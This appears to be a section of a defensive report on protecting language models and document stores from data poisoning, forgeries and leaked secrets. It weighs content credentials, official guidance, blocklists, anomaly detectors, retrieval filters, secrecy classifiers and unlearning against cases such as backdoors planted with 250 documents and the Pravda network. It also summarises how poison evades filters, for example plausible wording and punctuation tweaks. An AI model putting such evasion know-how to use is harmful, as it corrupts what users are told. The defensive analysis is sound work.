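Content credentials use the same method to protect a record attached to a photograph, recording or document. The record can list who made the file, which tools they used and what edits followed. *Content Credentials* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with Australian, Canadian and British agencies, stresses that such a record does not show whether the content is true. The record contains claims with a verifiable signature, and the reader still has to decide whether to trust the signer. If RT had cut a sentence from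 the Taurus recording and then signed it, the signature would still have correctly identified RT as the publisher.

Signatures would have helped most against the forged orders of 2026, such as the "Operation Sindoor 2.0" letter. If India's defence ministry routinely signed its letters and published them on its website, anyone could have looked for the signed original and found none. The NSA paper similarly notes that when people consistently sign their media, fakes of them are harder to pass off. It also warns against distrusting a file merely because it has no credentials, since signing is optional and people may leave credentials out for privacy or technical reasons. A missing signature is therefore good evidence of forgery only when the supposed author signs everything.

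Leaked documents rarely carry a digital signature that outsiders can check. Teixeira typed out some documents and photographed printouts of others, and CyberBerkut posted screenshots. None of these methods copies a signature. Even if a leaker released the original file, an agency could keep the public key for its internal documents on its own network. It would have good reason to, because a signature that anyone could check would authenticate every leak, which American officials refused to do in 2023. The signature would also fail if the leaker changed anything. For the Challenger pages, a failed check would not have shown that the player had altered the markings but not the technical contents.

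A sturdier version of content credentials adds a hidden watermark to an image and keeps a database of fingerprints that still match after small changes to the image. According to the NSA paper, experimenters have recovered credentials from printed copies this way. In principle, the watermark in a briefing slide might survive being printed and photographed with a phone. The Pentagon already knew which casualty figures were original, but outsiders could use the watermark to find out only if the Pentagon let them look it up.

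Text is harder to check. The same paper rated it the least tested kind of media in January 2025, partly because plain text often has no file-level record to sign. Even when a page has credentials, a pipeline that converts it to plain text would discard them, so a developer would have to check them first and store the result with the text.

Attackers can also turn provenance systems against genuine material. A Microsoft report on media authentication (2026) describes "reversal" attacks, which make authentic content appear synthetic or synthetic content appear authentic. Such an attack could help a government discredit a real leak that embarrassed it. Podolyak dismissed the 2023 papers as "photoshopped" without technical evidence, and a reversal attack could have produced apparent evidence for his claim.

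### Fingerprints, snapshots and official advice

The NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), written with other American, Australian, New Zealand and British agencies, applies these tools to training data. It advises whoever compiles a data set to publish a fingerprint of every file, and whoever downloads the files to discard any that no longer match their fingerprints. The developer should then sign the whole collection and store it in a database that records every change. If the database fails its check before a training run, the developer should stop the run and look for the modification.

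These steps would defeat the expired-domain attack that Carlini and colleagues described, but they would not catch the casualty slide. Somebody altered it before any developer could have collected it, so a fingerprint would only confirm that the wrong numbers had not changed since. NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, a later guide from agencies in eight countries, states that fingerprints and signatures verify data against its source and miss any changes made before publication.

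For sites such as Wikipedia, the 2025 guidance repeats Carlini and colleagues' advice to randomise or delay snapshots. Neither measure would keep out a citation of a Pravda site that editors had left in place for months.

According to the guidance, a web crawl has no trusted curator and no original version to fingerprint, and filtering at this scale is "a best-effort endeavor". Its main suggestion is to check for consensus. For example, a developer could trust an image and its caption only if they appear together on many different websites, since an attacker would then have to poison many sites.

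Consensus among sites is a poor test of whether a news report is accurate. Several outlets carried the Associated Press story with the altered casualty figures, so the wrong numbers would have passed a consensus check. The guidance also recommends removing duplicates, which would remove the site count that the check relies on. A developer who wanted to do both would have to record where the copies came from before deleting them, then count original sources rather than sites.

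The guidance also suggests adding enough clean data to outnumber the poisoned examples if there are few of them. That can dilute a false claim about a well-known tank, but it hardly helps against a backdoor, as Souly and colleagues showed five months after the guidance appeared.

Under one recommendation in the guidance, an organisation that cannot check web-crawled data for malicious or inaccurate material should not use it until some system of trust exists. Following this strictly would be drastic, because no agency can check billions of pages and the commercial models on GenAI.mil learned largely from such pages. In practice an agency would have to rely on the guidance's request that model developers certify that their training data contained no known compromised material. That certificate has limited value because it does not cover material the developer doesn't know is compromised.

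A permanent record of every change also causes trouble when the data include a leaked secret. Hershkovitz notes that unchangeable ledgers can conflict with privacy laws that require deletion. An agency that found a classified manual in its unclassified collection would face the same conflict.

### Screening by site, copy and oddity

The simplest filter is a blocklist, which drops any page whose address is on a list. The TildeOpen team used one against the Pravda network in training, and chatbot operators can apply one to the pages their chatbots retrieve. A blocklist would have kept out almost all of the network's own pages with little effort. It misses claims that have spread to other sites, as NewsGuard's audits and *SWARM* showed.

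In one small experiment, filtering by source after retrieval made hardly any difference. *Detecting Is Not Resolving* (2026) reports that when 30 per cent of the documents were poisoned, a model with 1.5 billion weights failed 14.7 per cent of the time without a filter and 15.0 per cent with a source filter. Even a perfect filter, which removed exactly the poisoned documents, gave mixed results. It lowered the failure rate to 10.3 per cent in that test, but when 10 per cent of the documents were poisoned, the model failed more often with this filter than without one. So the model was probably making many mistakes unrelated to the poison, and the test is weak evidence about larger models.

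In the same work, only 6 per cent of the documents retrieved were of high quality, although 60 per cent of the collection was. The poor documents used simple, confident language that matched the questions more closely. A forged page that states a missile's range without qualification may therefore rank above a careful assessment that discusses the uncertainty.

Deduplication reduces the weight of a forgery that spreads as identical copies, but it may keep the altered casualty slide and discard the original.

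Anomaly detectors represent each document as a list of numbers, learn where ordinary documents lie, and flag those that lie far from them. Hershkovitz thinks these methods take little compute and work well against crude attacks, but are easy to evade with normal-looking poison. The gibberish in the 250-document experiment is crude in this sense because hundreds of random tokens in a row stand out.

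Plausible text is harder to detect. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes tests of three anomaly detectors and a language model acting as judge on poisoned fine-tuning examples. Most of the setups detected none of the examples, because they read like ordinary questions and answers on the subject. A forged Indian Army order written in correct official language would be hard to detect for the same reason.

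General quality filters do not check facts either. Zhang and colleagues, who traced the output of the Poison Fountain service, ran its program code through a public filtering pipeline. About two thirds of the samples contained invented facts, misused functions or broken logic. The pipeline kept 93.6 per cent of this code and 95.0 per cent of real code. A trivial change in punctuation raised the survival rate of nonsense pages made to trap crawlers from 16.4 to 91.9 per cent. These filters favour text with the right format, which forgers of official letters work hard to imitate.

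#### Detectors that block almost everything

Some defences for retrieval systems appear to catch nearly all poisoned passages. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026) shows that they can also wrongly flag many good documents, and that researchers seldom report how often this happens (the false-positive rate). This rate differed by a factor of more than a hundred between defences with almost identical miss rates. At one extreme, a defence achieved its low miss rate by blocking most of the good documents as well.

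A defence called TrustRAG gave the model no documents for 84 of 100 questions. This is defensible, since for 86 of the questions the five best matches were all poisoned. For the missile report and its forty copies, an empty result would be better than a confident answer of 900 km. But the analyst would still not learn that three sound reports gave 400 km. A system that grouped the documents by origin would show her this.

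### Software that recognises secrets

Leaked documents need a different kind of screening because their contents may be true. Several teams have trained classifiers to separate secret text from ordinary text, and have usually tested them on old government records labeled with their original secrecy levels.

Classifiers can score well by relying on secrecy markings, which makes sensitive documents look easier to detect than they are. *Benchmarking Classical and Transformer-Based Models for Document Sensitivity Classification* (Zainab, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) tested classifiers on American diplomatic cables from WikiLeaks. A simple word-counting classifier was 99.0 per cent accurate on the raw cables, many of which contained clues such as an "(S)" for secret at the start of a paragraph. After the team removed these clues and built a balanced set of 16,000 cables, the same kind of classifier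 was 86.3 per cent accurate.

A classifier trained on the content of diplomats' writing would have had some chance of catching the Challenger pages, even though the player had altered their markings. But that training is poorly suited to tables about armour, and the classifier could not have read a scan that had not been converted to text.

The best model in the cable test was BERT, a language model. It found 86.7 per cent of the sensitive cables (its recall), and 92.2 per cent of the cables it flagged were sensitive (its precision). These figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 8 per cent of the harmless cables. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Identify State Secrets* (Souza, Coelho and colleagues, 2016) reports similar results on nearly a million State Department cables from the 1970s. The software in that study found 90 per cent of the classified cables with fewer than 11 per cent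 false positives. Useful signs included military operations, international negotiations and messages between senior officials.

Top Secret documents are harder to detect because there are few examples. Gelbard and Hamilton used declassified records from the DISC data set in *Artificial Intelligence for Derivative Security Classification*, a 2025 report from MIT Lincoln Laboratory. Their best model found just over 70 per cent of the Top Secret documents. Older methods had similar overall accuracy but found fewer of these documents. The researchers warn that they had little training data and that officials may have mislabelled some of the documents.

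None of these classifiers can distinguish a new leak from a properly declassified record, or a genuine secret document from a good forgery. A developer who wants neither leaks nor forgeries can accept having both flagged. But removing declassified records too would be a real loss, especially in a model meant for defence analysts.

#### The Pentagon's classification pilot

The Pentagon plans to use AI in classifying documents. Lawrence reported that on 5 October 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a small trial of an Air Force system called the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME). The trial is to begin within six months. If it succeeds, ACME will become the department's single reference for original classification decisions, which designated officials now make. The Air Force had complained of high error rates and frequent over-classification, and the department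 has a backlog of about 140 million paper pages.

Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Lawrence that automation could correct documents that people had mislabelled. It could also make mistakes faster. An error rate of 1 per cent would affect 1.4 million pages of the backlog. The Pentagon did not immediately say which AI models the pilot would use.

Better labels would not have prevented the leaks in 2023 and 2024, because Teixeira and Rahman knew the documents were classified and took them anyway.

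### Two hundred and fifty bad documents in a billion

Even a very accurate detector struggles when bad documents are extremely rare. Suppose a corpus has a billion documents, of which 250 are bad. A detector finds all 250 and wrongly flags only 1 per cent of the good ones:

false alarms = 0.01 × 999,999,750 ≈ 10 million

precision = 250 / (250 + 10 million) ≈ 0.0025%

Only about one flag in 40,000 is correct. At one minute per flagged document, finding the 250 by hand would take more than 80 years of full-time work.

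Real detectors wrongly flag more than 1 per cent of clean examples. *TraceGuard* (2026) describes a filter for poisoned multimodal data, such as images paired with text, that found 98.4 per cent of poisoned examples on average and wrongly flagged 5.4 per cent of clean ones. The table applies the filter's rates, and those of the cable classifiers, to the same imaginary corpus. For the classifiers, the 250 bad documents would be leaked secrets.

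| Detector | Bad documents found | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Imaginary detector | 250 | 10 million |
| *TraceGuard* | 246 | 54 million |
| BERT, tested by Zainab and colleagues | 217 | About 81 million |
| Souza and colleagues | 225 | Up to 110 million |

A balanced test set can be misleading. In the cable test, BERT's precision was 92 per cent because about half the cables were sensitive. If only one in a thousand were, the same recall and false-positive rate would give a precision of about 1 per cent.

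Developers could delete flagged documents without reviewing them and lose little in total volume. Olmo 3's first rules alone removed 84.6 per cent of the crawled documents, and this would remove about another 1 per cent. But the wrongly flagged documents would tend to be unusual ones, such as pages full of part numbers or reports on obscure equipment. If a minor coastal radar has only three genuine pages, a filter that deletes two of them makes it easier for a forger to supply most of the text about that radar.

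False alarms are much less of a problem in small collections. If a ministry has 10,000 documents for fine-tuning and 250 are bad, the 1 per cent detector raises only about 98 false alarms. Nearly three quarters of its flags are correct, and one person could review all of them in a few days. With TraceGuard's rates, about a third would be correct. The same applies to new files entering an agency's document store. These figures assume that the detector recognises a well-made forgery, but the fine-tuning tests in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* suggest that it may not.

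### Source labels and voting during training

A developer who cannot remove every false document can try to limit what the model learns from them, for example by putting the source's name or web address in front of each document. The model could then learn separately what a defence ministry and an anonymous blog tend to publish. When an analyst asks a question, the developer could supply a trusted source's label to steer the answer.

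The evidence that provenance labels would have helped is indirect and mixed. Krasheninnikov and colleagues argue that models can learn to give more weight to reliable sources, but source names made little difference in Slocum and colleagues' experiments. Neither team tested whether labels on ordinary web pages would protect a model from a planted military claim.

If labels work, they would help with the Pravda network, whose pages share recognisable addresses, although a Wikipedia sentence that cites a Pravda site would carry Wikipedia's label. They would have done little about the altered casualty figures, which also appeared under the names of reputable news organisations.

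Another approach is to divide the data, train a separate model on each part and let the models vote. Hershkovitz and the NSA guidance on training data recommend it for some systems. It might work well against a small backdoor. If a developer splits 250 poisoned documents at random among ten models, each receives about 25, and in Souly and colleagues' experiments even 100 were too few to create a backdoor. But each model would learn from only a tenth of the good text, and a forger could plant ten times as many documents. A false claim that thousands of websites repeat would reach all ten models.

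### Tracing an answer to the training text

When a model gives a wrong figure, an investigator may want to know whether a particular forgery was in its training corpus. *Data Portraits* (Marone and Van Durme, 2023) describes a compact tool for checking this. The tool cuts the corpus into strips of 50 characters, maps each strip to a few positions in a long row of bits, and switches those bits on. To check a document, it tests every run of 50 characters in the text. A run that is identical to one of the corpus strips always matches, and about one in a thousand other runs matches by accident.

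Several matches exactly 50 characters apart are much stronger evidence than a single match. If accidental matches are independent, the chance of three in a row is about one in a billion. Any passage of at least 99 characters copied exactly from the corpus must contain one whole 50-character strip, so the tool cannot miss it. For the Pile, an openly documented corpus, the tool's row of bits took up 27 gigabytes, about 3 per cent of the size of the text.

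This tool is far more reliable than a completion test, which can easily miss documents that a model trained on. It could also help with leaks. Because the tool stores no readable text, a developer could publish it without republishing the corpus. An agency could then download it to a secure network and check its leaked manuals there without telling anyone which documents were genuine. The agency would have to reveal something only if it asked the developer to delete a match.

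The tool needs the developer's cooperation, though, and finds only exact wording. An investigator could use it to check whether a known transcription of the altered slide was in the corpus, but not to find a newsletter that reported the figure of 71,500 in different words. A match also does not prove that the document caused the model's answer, since the model may have learned the figure elsewhere.

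### Whether only retraining removes poison

Several experiments suggest that DFRLab overstates the problem when it argues that, once harmful content is in a model's weights, "the only fix is a full (and extremely expensive) retrain". Later training greatly weakened a backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo and deactivated another in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*. Synthetic documents can override facts a model has already learned, so they should also be able to replace a false radar range with the correct one, although Slocum and colleagues did not test such a repair.

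All these repairs require the developer to know what is wrong. A developer who has found one false claim about a radar can train the model against it, but could not write corrections for every claim in the millions of articles the Pravda network has published, or for a trigger that nobody has discovered. Changing a model's answers may also leave some of what it originally learned in place, and the TrojAI researchers regard completely removing a known backdoor as an unsolved problem.

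Unlearning is meant to remove the influence of particular documents. Hershkovitz, writing for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, describes two versions. In exact unlearning, developers retrain on clean portions of the data, which can take less computation than starting again if they divided the training into separate parts beforehand. In approximate unlearning, they adjust the existing weights to counteract the bad documents. Hershkovitz judges that current methods often leave hidden effects behind, but gives no measurements. Another remedy, pruning, removes parts of the network that seem to produce the bad behaviour. It is best suited to a backdoor with a distinct pattern of activity, and is less promising for false information about a radar, which may affect answers on many subjects.

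Hershkovitz is also pessimistic about finding the damage in a finished model. He writes that when less than 1 per cent of the training data is poisoned, many of the best detectors do only slightly better than chance. The TrojAI detectors did much better on some backdoors that worked almost every time. Hershkovitz still considers full retraining on verified clean data the most reliable remedy, and recommends preventing contamination.

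DFRLab is roughly right if the aim is to guarantee that the poison is gone, but a smaller repair may be enough to stop a model from repeating one known falsehood. DFRLab's phrase also leaves out a weakness of retraining, which is that the new model will learn from the bad documents again if the developer has not found them. A later crawl may contain more of them than the first.

### The defences set against the cases

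The middle column below gives the most relevant published measurement, which was often made on different material. The last column is a judgement of how well the defence would have worked.

| Case and most promising defence | Measured | Judgement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Altered casualty slide: compare with an earlier copy | No test of automatic filters on the slide | Would have caught it, as Bellingcat did; ordinary filters would not |
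| War Thunder manuals: secrecy classifier | Found 87% of sensitive cables and wrongly flagged about 8% of the others | Weaker on manuals, and no use on unread scans |
| DRDO files and forged orders: routine signing by the ministry | No relevant test | Good against invented letters; little help with leaked files unless outsiders can check them |
| Pravda network: site blocklist | Blocking stopped some citations, but similar claims arrived from other sites | Would remove the network's own pages and miss its claims elsewhere |
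| Planted web comments: ordinary quality filters | 5.5% of captured comments passed | Removes most comments, true and false alike |
| 250-document backdoor: anomaly detection, then clean training | Later training weakened some backdoors and left others working | Would probably catch gibberish, but not a trigger in ordinary prose |
| Documents that teach false facts: review of small training sets | Warning labels barely weakened plausible claims | Practical for thousands of documents, hopeless for a billion |
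| Chinese intelligence models: specialists who check incoming documents | No published test | Would stop crude forgeries, but perhaps not a false manual from a trusted spy |
| American document stores: signed reports, grouped by origin | One poison filter left the model with no documents for 84 of 100 questions | Would expose outside forgeries and repeated copies, but not a genuine report that is wrong |
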